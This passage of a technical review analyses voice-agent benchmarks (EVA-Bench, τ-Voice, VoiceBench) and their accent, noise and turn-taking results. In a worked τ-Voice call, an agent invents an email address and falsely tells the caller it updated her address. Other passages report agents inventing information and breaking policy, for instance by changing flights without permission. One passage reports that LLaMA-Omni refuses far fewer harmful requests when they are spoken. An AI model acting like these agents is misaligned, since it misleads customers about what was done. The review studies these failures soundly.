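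GPT-Realtime-1.5 is the exception among the speech-to-speech models. It gained 4.1 points with the accent alone, which may well be chance, but lost a significant 9.2 points with accent and noise combined. Its EVA-A pass rate also fell significantly with both, by 6.0 points, as it had with noise alone. The combination therefore probably reduces its accuracy, though much less than it reduces the accuracy of most cascades.

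Bogavelli and colleagues warn that twelve systems are too few for broad conclusions about architectures. The speech-to-speech group is especially narrow, with two models from OpenAI and one from Google. Adding one robust cascade or one fragile speech-to-speech model would change the averages considerably.

### Accent and noise together

Cascades lost an average of 18.4 points with accent and noise together, close to the 20.6-point sum of their average losses from each alone. The two Nova-3 cascades also had combined losses close to the sum. The one with GPT-5.4 lost 31.4 points, compared with a sum of 34.3, and the one with GPT-5.4-mini lost 31.3, compared with 30.8.

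Other systems don't follow this rule. The Ink-whisper cascade lost 18.3 points with accent and noise combined, although its separate losses add up to only 10.7. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 9.2 points, against a sum of 1.4. Noise may have masked sounds that these systems needed to understand the accent. The Cohere cascade lost 14.6 points, less than its sum of 24.8. It completes only about a third of tasks in quiet, so many of the calls that noise might have spoiled may already have failed because of the accent. Each comparison combines three uncertain estimates, so these patterns are worth testing but not yet established.

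### What was left after the losses

Subtracting the losses under both perturbations from the clean scores gives a rough estimate of how often each agent still succeeds:

| System | Clean | Loss with both | Approximate result | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | 73.6% | 4.5 | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 9.2 | 65% | 12% |
| Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B | 63.7% | 6.2 | 58% | 10% |
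| Gemini-3-Flash hybrid | 67.4% | 10.4 | 57% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 47.3% | 2.2 | 45% | 5% |
| Ultravox-Realtime | 47.3% | 9.0 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 34.5% | 3.2 | 31% | 9% |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 31.4 | 30% | 52% |
| Cohere + Gemma-4-26B | 33.8% | 14.6 | 19% | 43% |
| Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 | 37.4% | 18.3 | 19% | 49% |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B | 41.7% | 22.8 | 19% | 55% |
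| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | 46.5% | 31.3 | 15% | 67% |

These are estimates because the clean scores cover all 213 scenarios, while the losses cover only 90 of them. Both sets weight the three domains equally, so the mismatch should be small.

By this estimate, cascades have both the best result and the five worst results with an accented caller in a coffee shop. In quiet, Nova-3 with GPT-5.4 passes EVA-A more often than any other system, but it completes only about half as many tasks when the accent and noise are combined. That puts it level with GPT-Realtime-mini, which completes little more than half as many tasks as Nova-3 with GPT-5.4 in quiet.

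GPT-Realtime-mini lost 3.9 points under the accent, while the Cohere cascade lost 17.6 from almost the same clean score. This suggests that GPT-Realtime-mini's small loss was not simply the result of a low clean score.

### Turn-taking and the floor in EVA-X

Noise significantly lowered the turn-taking scores of ten of the twelve systems. Bogavelli and colleagues call turn-taking the measure most sensitive to the perturbations and say that 81% of its results show significant degradation, but the figure is 67% in their per-system results. Of the 36 changes in turn-taking, 29 (81%) are significant, and five of those are improvements, which leaves 24 significant losses.

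EVA-X is a misleading way to compare the architectures in noise. The speech-to-speech models lost an average of 16 EVA-X points (23.0 for GPT-Realtime-1.5, 14.3 for GPT-Realtime-mini and 11.5 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live), while the cascades lost only 3. Yet turn-taking scores fell more for the cascades, by 0.12 compared with 0.08 for the speech-to-speech models.

Most cascades' EVA-X scores in clean calls were too low to fall much. Nova-3 with GPT-5.4, for example, passed in 0.7% of clean calls, so its EVA-X pass rate fell by only 0.4 points in noise, even though its turn-taking score fell by more than half. The Whisper cascade, which had the highest clean pass rate of any cascade at 27.3%, lost 16.1 points under the accent, 20.6 in noise and 21.7 with both.

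Small losses matter a lot for the speech-to-speech models because their average turn-taking scores in clean conditions are only just above the pass mark of 0.8. Noise lowered GPT-Realtime-1.5's average by 0.10, which would have caused many calls that had narrowly passed to fail.

Timing may not be the only cause. In noise, the conversation progression score also fell by 0.11 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 0.08 for GPT-Realtime-mini, both significant drops. A caller in a noisy place might therefore have to repeat information even when these models complete the task.

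The data fit Bogavelli and colleagues' conclusion that speech-to-speech models decline mainly in the caller's experience, while cascades decline in both accuracy and experience. However, EVA-X does not show that noise disrupts the timing of speech-to-speech models more than that of cascades.

### Scores that improved

Some scores rose when the caller became harder to understand. The Parakeet cascade's turn-taking improved by 0.12 under the accent but worsened by 0.16 in noise. The Cohere cascade's turn-taking fell by 0.17 under the accent but improved by 0.10 in noise, where its EVA-X pass rate also rose by 7.9 points. The Gemini hybrid's turn-taking improved in all three conditions, but its clean score was only 0.02, meaning that almost all its replies earned no marks for timing. Its largest gain raised the score to about 0.11, and it still passed EVA-X in none of its calls.

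Bogavelli and colleagues don't explain these gains, and they are too large and too statistically significant to dismiss as chance. Two explanations are plausible, but neither fits every case:

- The French-accented voice may end its phrases in a way that lets the turn detector respond sooner. This would help slow agents such as the Parakeet cascade and the Gemini hybrid. But the other five cascades on Pipecat used the same default detector and all lost between 0.12 and 0.17 under the accent, including the equally slow Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 cascade.
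- An agent that mishears a code may ask a quick question instead of making a slow tool call. This could apply to the Gemini hybrid, which completed far fewer tasks under the accent, but the Parakeet cascade completed nearly as many as before.

Timings for individual turns, split by whether the agent called a tool, would help to test both ideas.

The two GPT-Realtime models lost fewer EVA-X points with the accent and noise together than with noise alone. The loss fell from 23.0 to 11.5 points for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and from 14.3 to 3.2 for GPT-Realtime-mini. An accent is unlikely to make noisy speech easier to follow. The accented caller also had a different voice, so a likelier explanation is that this voice stood out better against the coffee shop noise or left clearer pauses. If so, the voice could also have affected the accent results, in either direction.

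#### Faithfulness

Under the accent, the faithfulness score rose by 0.11 for the Cohere cascade, 0.09 for the Whisper cascade and 0.06 for the cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4-mini. The last cascade also scored 0.12 higher in noise than in clean audio. All four gains are significant, but task completion for these cascades fell by 12 to 19 points in the same conditions.

The agents probably had fewer chances to break a rule, so the gains in faithfulness don't show that accents or noise made them more careful. If an agent can't find a caller's booking because it misheard the confirmation code, the call never reaches the stage where the agent might quote the wrong fee or change a flight without permission. Bogavelli and colleagues raise the same issue about a different comparison. Speech-to-speech models broke policy in 24.6 percentage points more conversations on average, but systems that don't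 finish a call have fewer chances to break policy.

For the Gemini hybrid, faithfulness fell by 0.14 with the accent, 0.09 with noise and 0.15 with both. At least part of this drop may be due to the stricter scoring rule on mishearings for systems that take in audio. The rule can't explain the whole drop, since it also applies to Ultravox-Realtime, whose faithfulness didn't change significantly.

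Speech fidelity, which concerns the agent's speech, changed little for most systems. This is reassuring because the perturbations altered only the caller's speech. The largest change was a drop of 0.05, for the cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4-mini under both perturbations.

### Key entities and task completion

Among the seven cascades, those whose recognisers transcribed more key entities correctly also completed more tasks (correlation r = 0.93, p = 0.002). Cascades that transcribed fewer than 70% of key entities correctly completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others.

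A causal link is plausible, since a misheard code can stop a call at authentication. Bogavelli and colleagues describe transcription as a candidate bottleneck, and seven systems are too few to support a much stronger claim. A standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be much weaker than the headline figure. The correlation also holds within each of the three domains, at 0.88 to 0.93, but these results aren't independent because they come from the same seven cascades.

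The language models could also account for part of the correlation. Each recogniser was paired with a particular language model. The Scribe cascade, for example, uses the strong Gemini-3-Flash. If the better recognisers tended to have better language models, task completion would rise with transcription accuracy even if transcription mattered less than it appears to. The language model clearly matters, as the two cascades that share the Nova-3 recogniser differ by 14 points in quiet.

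Transcription accuracy may depend partly on the language model, since an agent that reads codes back prompts the simulated caller to repeat any misheard ones more clearly. Apart from transcription errors, many cascades often failed to respond at all to short utterances or spelled-out details. This partly explains why the share of conversations that reached a proper end was 15.2 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models.

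The correlation compares different cascades with each other. Linking transcription to robustness would require checking whether the cascades whose key-entity accuracy fell most under accent or noise also had the largest drops in task completion. This check would not explain the speech-to-speech models' failures, because key-entity accuracy is measured only for cascades.

### The multilingual extension

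ServiceNow extended the benchmark to other languages in December 2026, in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written news summary of that announcement, ServiceNow tested six voice agents on the 213 scenarios in nine languages. It adapted the scenarios to each language but kept the tasks and business rules. All six agents did worse than in English, losing an average of 17 points for accuracy and 11 for the caller's experience. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese and 26 in Korean, but only 6 in German.

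The ranking also changed. In English, Cartesia Managed Agents scored 0.86 for accuracy and ElevenLabs' ElevenAgents scored 0.79. In Japanese they fell to 0.32 and 0.26, behind Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 0.50. No system succeeded in all nine languages in more than 12% of scenarios. Cartesia's agent did so in only 7%, although it succeeded in 86% in English.

These losses measure something different from the accent results. When a caller speaks English with a French accent, only the sound of the caller's speech changes, and the agent's language model and synthesiser still work in English. When the whole call is in Japanese, the agent has to recognise Japanese, reason about a Japanese conversation and pronounce its replies correctly. It could understand the caller perfectly and still fail because of its language model or synthesiser, so the Japanese scores can't predict how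 these agents would handle a Japanese speaker calling in English.

In the May experiment, the highest EVA-A pass rate was 50.4%. If the new English accuracy scores use the same measure, Cartesia's and ElevenLabs' newer agents are far ahead of all twelve systems in quiet English calls. The multilingual results don't include accented English or added noise, so they don't show whether the newer agents are also more robust.

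## τ-Voice: three speech-to-speech services on customer-service calls

In EVA-Bench, a French-accented voice barely changed the average task completion of the speech-to-speech models. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech-to-speech services with a wider range of accents, and task completion fell by 18 percentage points for one of them. The published results show how much the services differ and give separate figures for accent, noise and turn-taking. They include no cascades, so they can't show which architecture is more robust.

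Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, developed the benchmark with Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton. It came out on 18 March 2026 as part of a larger release called τ³-Bench, according to co-author Barres's website, and later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

### Tasks and the simulated caller

The benchmark has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 50 for an airline. The tasks, tools, policies and scoring come from an existing benchmark for text agents, so a text agent's score can serve as a reference point. As in EVA-Bench, a call succeeds only if the database ends in the required state. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the caller certain things.

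In one of the shop's tasks, a customer called Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one available. She also mistyped her address and wants it corrected on her profile and her orders. She can't remember her email address, so the agent must first find her account from her name and postcode, then make four changes to the database.

GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines and ElevenLabs' synthesiser speaks them. A program passes audio in both directions between caller and agent in 200-millisecond steps, so the two can talk over each other. The services tested don't require a simulated call to run in real time, so GPT-4.1 can take as long as necessary between steps. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt the agent or murmur "mm-hmm".

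All three services had explicit instructions for recovering from a misheard name. The agent must have callers spell out names, email addresses and account numbers letter by letter, and ask again if a lookup fails. The caller can repeat a detail once or twice.

### How the caller's audio is made

Sierra's researchers ran every task in a "clean" and a "realistic" condition. For the shop's tasks only, they also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one factor at a time:

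| Condition | Caller's voice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Two American voices | None |
| Noise | Two American voices | Background noise, sudden sounds, muffling and lost audio |
| Accents | Five other voices | None |
| Turn-taking | Two American voices | Interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and sneezes, remarks to someone else |
| Realistic | Five other voices | All of the above |

All five conditions use G.711 telephone compression. Any harm it does lowers the clean score too, so it doesn't count towards the measured losses.

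The noise condition combines four changes to the audio:

- Background noise plays throughout the call at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which drifts by up to 3 dB either way. Each call uses one recording: people talking, television news, a busy street, or a street with a metro.
- Sudden sounds, such as a car horn, a siren, a barking dog or a ringing phone, occur about once a minute at random times. Their signal-to-noise ratio is between −5 and +10 dB, so a horn can be stronger than the caller's voice.
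- Muffling affects a random 20% of the caller's utterances.
- Lost audio comes from a Gilbert–Elliott model, which switches at random between a good state with no losses and a bad state in which each piece of audio has a 20% chance of disappearing. Losses therefore cluster, as they do on a poor connection. Each one removes 150 milliseconds of sound, and the target is an average loss of 2%.

A lower score in the noise condition could come from any of these. A steady murmur at 15 dB may be harmless while a missing fragment of a spelled surname is not, but a single score doesn't separate their effects. The condition also leaves out coughs, sneezes and remarks such as "hold on a second", which a caller in a busy home would make. These belong to the turn-taking condition because they test whether the agent can tell what is addressed to it.

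### Clean and realistic scores

Each cell in the table below gives task completion in the clean condition, then in the realistic one. The last row is the average of the three domains.

| Domain | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 45% → 30% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% |
| Airline | 28% → 30% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% |
| Telecoms | 20% → 18% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% |
| Average | 31% → 26% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% |

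Google's service lost the fewest points on average, and Ray and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the three. That conclusion depends on the airline and telecoms calls, where it completed only 28% and 20% of tasks in clean audio, so its scores had little room to fall. In retail, its completion rate fell by a third, while xAI's fell by a fifth.

A second run of the retail tasks supports this reading. With both runs pooled, Google and xAI each lost 13.2 points and OpenAI lost 24.6. All three losses are statistically significant after the Holm correction, although xAI's is only narrowly so (p = 0.044).

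GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, 34 points more than the best voice service did even in clean audio. The benchmark's ICML summary attributes this gap largely to voice. But none of the three services uses GPT-5, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, scored only 54% in text, 3 points above the best voice service in clean audio. Much of the gap may therefore reflect weaker language models, which would fail some of these tasks even if they recognized every word.

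### Accent, noise and turn-taking separately

The ablation covers only the 114 retail tasks. Figures in brackets are percentage-point changes from the clean score, and some are a point off the difference between the rounded scores.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise | 40% (−4) | 67% (−4) | 46% (−2) | 51% (−4) |
| Accents | 44% (−1) | 60% (−11) | 30% (−18) | 44% (−10) |
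| Turn-taking | 33% (−11) | 57% (−14) | 52% (+4) | 47% (−7) |
| Realistic | 30% (−15) | 45% (−26) | 39% (−10) | 38% (−17) |

Accents had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between services. With accented voices, xAI lost more than a third of its successful calls and Google lost almost none. Google's main weakness was turn-taking, where it lost 11 points. OpenAI lost more than 10 points from both accents and turn-taking. No service lost more than 4 points from noise.

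### Sampling error with 114 tasks

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 114, that is 4.7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points. xAI's 18-point loss under the accents is well outside this margin, OpenAI's 11-point loss is just inside it, and the losses of 2 to 4 points in noise are far inside it.

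This calculation treats the two conditions as if they used different tasks. They used the same ones, so a paired test is more sensitive, and the percentages are precise enough to work out how many calls each service completed. OpenAI completed five fewer calls in noise than in clean audio. The strongest evidence of an effect would be if noise spoiled five calls and rescued none. If noise had no effect, each of those five calls would be equally likely to change in either direction, and all five would change in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. A loss of five calls therefore can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a paired sign test of a single run, whatever happened in the individual calls. Google's loss of five calls in noise, xAI's loss of two, and xAI's gain of four under realistic turn-taking can't be significant either.

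xAI's accent result passes the same test comfortably. It completed 55 calls in clean audio and 34 with the accented voices. Even in the least favourable case, in which those 34 were all calls it had failed in clean audio, the p-value would be about 0.03, and with a more plausible overlap it would be much lower. OpenAI lost 13 calls, which would be significant only if fewer than about 40 of the 114 tasks changed result in either direction.

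The ablation scores come from a single run. Ray and colleagues ran each retail condition twice, and their pooled rates for clean audio imply what the services scored in the other run. The next table gives completed calls out of 114, assuming that the ablation's clean scores come from one of the two pooled runs:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, run used in the ablation | 51 | 81 | 55 |
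| Clean, other run | 45 | 73 | 59 |
| Noise | 46 | 76 | 53 |
| Accents | 50 | 68 | 34 |
| Turn-taking | 38 | 65 | 59 |
| Realistic | 34 | 51 | 44 |

When the clean calls were repeated unchanged, OpenAI completed eight fewer and Google six fewer, larger drops than noise caused. xAI's apparent gain from realistic turn-taking also disappears, because it completed 59 calls both in that condition and in the repeated clean run.

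The accent results are more reliable. xAI's total of 34 calls is far below both of its clean totals. OpenAI's total of 68 is also below both of its clean totals, but its loss shrinks from 11 points to 8 when the baseline is the average of the two clean runs. Google's total of 50 is within the range of its two clean totals.

All three services did slightly worse in noise than in the ablation's clean run, so noise at this level may well lower scores slightly. The data are also compatible with no effect, or with a 10-point drop for one service. Paired tests on individual call results could narrow this range by showing how many tasks changed result in each direction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page offers 8,382 such results, covering all 278 tasks and twelve conditions.

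### Effects in combination

Google's separate losses add up to 19 calls, close to its loss of 17 in the realistic condition. OpenAI's add up to 34, compared with 30 in the realistic condition. Some overlap is expected, as in EVA-Bench, because a call can fail only once.

xAI's results don't follow this pattern. Its separate changes add up to a loss of 19 calls, but it lost only 11 in the realistic condition. It even completed ten more calls with accents, noise and realistic turn-taking together than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents. They don't propose a mechanism, and the difference of about 9 points is within the margin of error for two runs of 114 tasks. An unlucky accent run could have produced it. In that case, xAI's true accent loss would be somewhat smaller than 18 points.

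### Interruptions and sounds to ignore

Ray and colleagues also measured how the services behaved during calls. These figures cover all three domains:

| Behaviour | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's turns answered, clean | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Caller's turns answered, realistic | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Agent's interruptions per 100 caller turns, clean | 7 | 1 | 44 |
| Agent's interruptions per 100 caller turns, realistic | 21 | 14 | 84 |
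| "Mm-hmm" correctly ignored | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Coughs and sneezes correctly ignored | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Remarks to others correctly ignored | 45% | 10% | 21% |

OpenAI's service answered every turn but also reacted to almost every other sound. A cough or an "mm-hmm" usually made it stop talking or start a new reply, which is consistent with its 14-point loss in the turn-taking condition. Google's service left about one turn in five unanswered under realistic conditions. Ray and colleagues report nearly a third, but that figure averages in how often the agent failed to stop when interrupted.

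xAI's service interrupted callers nearly once per turn in realistic calls and nearly once every two turns in clean ones. This could matter a great deal while a caller is spelling a surname, yet its task completion didn't fall in the turn-taking condition. The link between conversational manners and completed tasks is evidently loose. The realistic figures also combine accents, noise and turn-taking, so they can't show whether an accent alone makes an agent interrupt more often.

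### What the accented voices have in common

All five voices in the accent condition come from written descriptions given to ElevenLabs' synthesiser, and those descriptions specify much more than an accent:

| Voice | Condition | Accent | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Delaney | Clean | American Midwest | Middle-aged, calm, clear |
| Lisa Brenner | Clean | American | Late 40s, tense, clipped |
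| Mildred Kaplan | Accents | None specified | Early 80s, needs help with the task |
| Arjun Roy | Accents | Bengali | Slow, distracted, sounds far away |
| Wei Lin | Accents | Sichuan Mandarin | Fast, upbeat, "ok audio quality" |
| Mamadou Diallo | Accents | French | Hurried, slightly annoyed |
| Priya Patil | Accents | Maharashtrian | Hurried, short sentences, faint room sound |

Mildred Kaplan's description mentions no accent, so part of the "accent" effect may be due to age. Arjun Roy's voice is meant to sound distant, which is closer to a recording fault than to an accent. Three of the five speak fast or in a hurry. An agent that relies on clear pauses between letters could struggle with all three even if it had no trouble with their vowels and consonants.

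This objection limits what we can conclude from the 18 points, but it doesn't explain the gap between services. All three received voices from the same set of descriptions, yet Google's service lost one call while xAI's lost 21. Something in these voices was much harder for xAI's service, perhaps the accents, the pace, the apparent distance or a combination. Scores for each voice would help find the cause, but they would rest on small numbers, since an even split gives each voice about 23 of the 114 tasks. A cleaner experiment would keep the same descriptions and change only the accent.

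Ray and colleagues call their accent findings "indicative rather than definitive" because the accents are synthetic. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a blog post about the benchmark, repeats the caution and leaves the use of recorded speakers to future work. With that caveat, Ray and colleagues see a fairness problem for xAI's users with non-American accents.

### Ninety-one failed calls

To find out why calls failed, two annotators labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. They agreed on 76 (84%) and settled the rest by discussion. The calls come from two groups of tasks. In the "voice-fragile" group, two text models succeeded but most of the voice services failed in clean audio. In the "noise-fragile" group, most of the services succeeded in clean audio but failed under realistic conditions.

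| First critical error | Voice-fragile | Noise-fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: reasoning or wrong action | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: missed speech or fell silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The noise-fragile group reflects accents and turn-taking as well as noise. The selection method also inflates the group, because it selects tasks that most services passed once and failed once, and some of those differences are due to chance. The repeated clean runs show how often that can happen.

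Mishearing was the first critical error in 23% of the voice-fragile failures and 33% of the noise-fragile ones. An increase was expected, but this one is small for groups of this size. Reasoning errors were at least as common in both groups, so mishearing was only part of the problem, even with the worst audio.

Logging in caused the most trouble. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and some fell silent after several failed attempts. Misheard letters could explain why accents can hurt performance so much in retail, where every call begins with an email address or a name and postcode. But the error labels can't be used to confirm this, because they don't separate accented calls from the rest.

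Audio problems and other mistakes can occur in the same call, as they did in Mei Patel's. She called from a busy street, speaking in the Wei Lin voice, and Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio answered. Before she had given any details, the agent made up an email address and searched for it. It then found her account from her spelled-out name and postcode, despite the accent, the traffic and its own interruptions.

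Later the agent offered to exchange the jigsaw for one with 500 pieces. Her answer, "Yes, please", was one of three lines that the simulator muffled. The agent stayed silent for about five seconds, she moved on to her address, and the exchange never took place. Muffling may well be the reason, although the agent had also ignored an earlier line that wasn't muffled. The agent then told her that it had updated the address on an order when it had not, an error that the audio can't explain. The agent made only one of the four changes.

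The abstract of a conference talk by Ray, *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, puts more weight on such chains of events. It reports that single transcription errors rarely cause failure, and attributes 94.8% of agents' failures to general conversational skills, such as taking turns and repairing misunderstandings, and hardly any to missing knowledge of the business. In the earlier labels, mishearing was the first critical error in 26 of the 77 failures attributed to the agent, so the two findings are compatible only if failures of "repair" include failing to recover from a misheard name.

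### Cascades and newer services

Ray and colleagues list cascades as future work. The software can already run them, but Sierra said in a May 2026 blog post that it had not yet published a comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also runs τ-Voice on speech-to-speech services. It tests cascades in a separate contest, where people speak to two anonymous agents and choose the one they prefer. In its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Inworld's standard cascade completed 69.9% of tasks. The callers use their own voices and surroundings, and nobody deliberately varies accent or noise, so the result is weak evidence about robustness.

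In April 2026, Sierra reported that the best speech-to-speech score had risen to 67%, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, from 30% for OpenAI's model of August 2025. Sierra credits most of the latest jump to the reasoning xAI added to its model. A large gain from better reasoning on the same tasks supports the view that much of the gap between voice and text in the original experiment came from the language models rather than the audio.

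Scores also depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the same xAI model. Sierra keeps its official voices private, so Artificial Analysis generated its own from adapted versions of the descriptions. The different voices could explain some of the 15-point difference, as could other settings.

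Artificial Analysis has since moved to a second version of the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.0 has 50 tasks in each domain, GPT-5.5 as the caller, and three trials per model. Its scores aren't comparable with those of version 1.0. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists these figures for recent services:

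| Service | τ-Voice score |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 75.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

The leaderboard's summary appears to mix the two versions, since some older models still have their version 1.0 scores. The low score for Gemini 3.8 Live might therefore not be comparable with the others. GPT-Live-1 also ran with a different setting for the simulated caller and with extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to a second model, Astra or Sol. Its scores with those two models differ by 15 points, which also suggests that the score depends heavily on the model that does the reasoning.

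None of these scores separates the effect of accent from that of noise. Version 2.0 gives the caller one of two designed voices and reports a single result for each domain. Grok Voice 3.0 completes far more tasks than the xAI service in the original experiment, but we can't tell from these scores whether it would still lose 18 points with an accented caller or none.

A newer test from Artificial Analysis, τ-Entity, comes closer to measuring a robustness gap for the newest services. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent phones a customer to collect one exact detail, such as a name, code or address. The agent attempts each task under three conditions: ordinary audio, heavy channel noise and heavy speech effects. A task counts as passed only if the agent gets the detail right in all three, so the overall score doesn't show which condition caused a failure. Publishing the three results separately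 would give a robustness gap for noise, but not for accents.

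## Spoken question answering: speech models compared with cascades

τ-Voice included no cascades, and most of the systems in EVA-Bench differ in their language models as well as in how they take in speech. Tests of spoken question answering allow closer comparisons. Researchers play one recorded question to each system and score its answer, usually without tools or further conversation. Most of the speech models in these tests take in audio but are scored on written answers. With a separate synthesiser, they would be hybrids. Cascades coped better with noise in the earlier tests, but a newer family of speech models did slightly better than cascades built on nearly the same language models.

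### VoiceBench

*VoiceBench* has 6,783 spoken instructions in eight tasks, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, following formatting instructions and refusing harmful requests. The first version came out in 2024, and a larger one appeared in TACL, a computational linguistics journal, in April 2026. Most of the recordings come from Google's speech synthesiser, and none lasts more than 30 seconds.

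GPT-4o-mini rates open-ended answers from 1 to 5. The other tasks are scored against a reference answer, a correct option or a fixed rule. The overall score is the average across the eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Where possible, each system also received the instructions in writing, which shows how much its score drops when they are spoken.

| System | Type | Written instructions | Spoken instructions |
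|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o | Cascade | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| Whisper + Llama-3.1-8B | Cascade | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Speech model | – | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini-Audio | Speech model | – | 82.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech model | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| DiVA | Speech model | 79.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Speech model | 72.6 | 39.0 |
| VITA | Speech model | 74.5 | 36.3 |
| Mini-Omni2 | Speech model | 41.9 | 33.2 |
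| Mini-Omni | Speech model | 40.6 | 30.2 |
| Moshi | Speech model | – | 30.0 |

Every open speech model in the table scored at least 21 points below the weaker cascade, while GPT-4o-Audio came within about a point of the stronger one. Newer models have since scored higher than both cascades. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists VoiceBench scores of 93.1 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 88.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

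VoiceBench tested accents with recordings of real speakers from 11 regions and with synthetic Australian, British, American and Indian voices. All the systems did noticeably worse with Indian and Philippine accents than with American, British or Australian ones, and the Llama cascade coped best. The drop was larger with real speakers than with synthetic voices, perhaps because synthesisers make accents too similar to standard English. EVA-Bench and τ-Voice both use synthetic accents, so they may understate the effect on real callers. Among the other speaker traits, speed mattered more than age, pitch or volume.

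The researchers also added white noise at several signal-to-noise ratios, simulated larger rooms to increase reverberation, stored the sound with fewer bits and clipped its peaks. These changes generally hurt performance more than the speaker traits did. The Llama cascade was again slightly more robust, and the researchers suggest that transcription filters out noise before it reaches the language model. But systems that used a version of Whisper to process the audio, including the cascade, declined in similar ways. VITA, which has its own speech encoder (the part that turns sound into numbers for the language model), was much more sensitive to accents and reverberation. This suggests that the quality of the encoder matters at least as much as the architecture.

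### Why the language models should match

LLaMA-Omni uses the same Whisper encoder as the weaker cascade and started from the same Llama model, but it scored 9 points lower on written instructions because its further training had weakened the language model. Its score fell another 34 points when the instructions were spoken. About 11 of those points came from a single task, refusing harmful requests, in which it refused 98% of written requests but only 11% of spoken ones. A low score on spoken instructions can therefore result from a model's training rather than from poor speech recognition.

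Differences in scores between speech models and cascades can also come from what their language models know rather than how well they recognize speech. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), Qwen2-Audio answered 8.2% of spoken trivia questions correctly, compared with 38.8% for a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. Billa attributes the low score to weak factual recall in the older language model inside Qwen2-Audio. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of conversations in Mandarin, likewise identifies the language model as the main influence on overall performance. EVA-Bench has one pair that shares a language model, the Scribe cascade and the Gemini hybrid, but most of its comparisons don't control for the language model.

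Comparing robustness gaps, the drops from clean to noisy scores, partly corrects for differences in language model strength, because a weak model lowers both scores. A stronger model might still be better at guessing the intended words from a garbled transcript. The evidence on this is mixed. In VoiceBench, spoken instructions lowered the GPT-4o cascade's score by 2.5 points and the Llama cascade's by 5.1.

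In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave four language models Whisper's transcripts of noisy questions. At −10 dB, the noisiest level, the models' scores were 63% to 71% of what they were on the original written questions. The strongest model gave better answers throughout but lost about the same share of its score as the others.

### The cascade equivalence hypothesis

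Billa's hypothesis is that a speech model and a cascade with the same language model will behave alike when the words alone determine the answer. Let A be the audio, T the recogniser's transcript and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reveals about the answer. The information that transcription loses is:

I(A; Y | T) = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

For a clearly spoken question about the capital of France, the audio contains almost no useful information that the transcript lacks, but this is not true for a question about whether the speaker is being sarcastic. When the audio adds almost nothing useful, Billa predicts that a speech model and a cascade will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

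However, the formula shows only that the transcript contains enough information, not that a speech model will extract the same words from the audio. If noise makes the recogniser drop a word that is still audible, the loss is no longer zero, so a speech model could do better.

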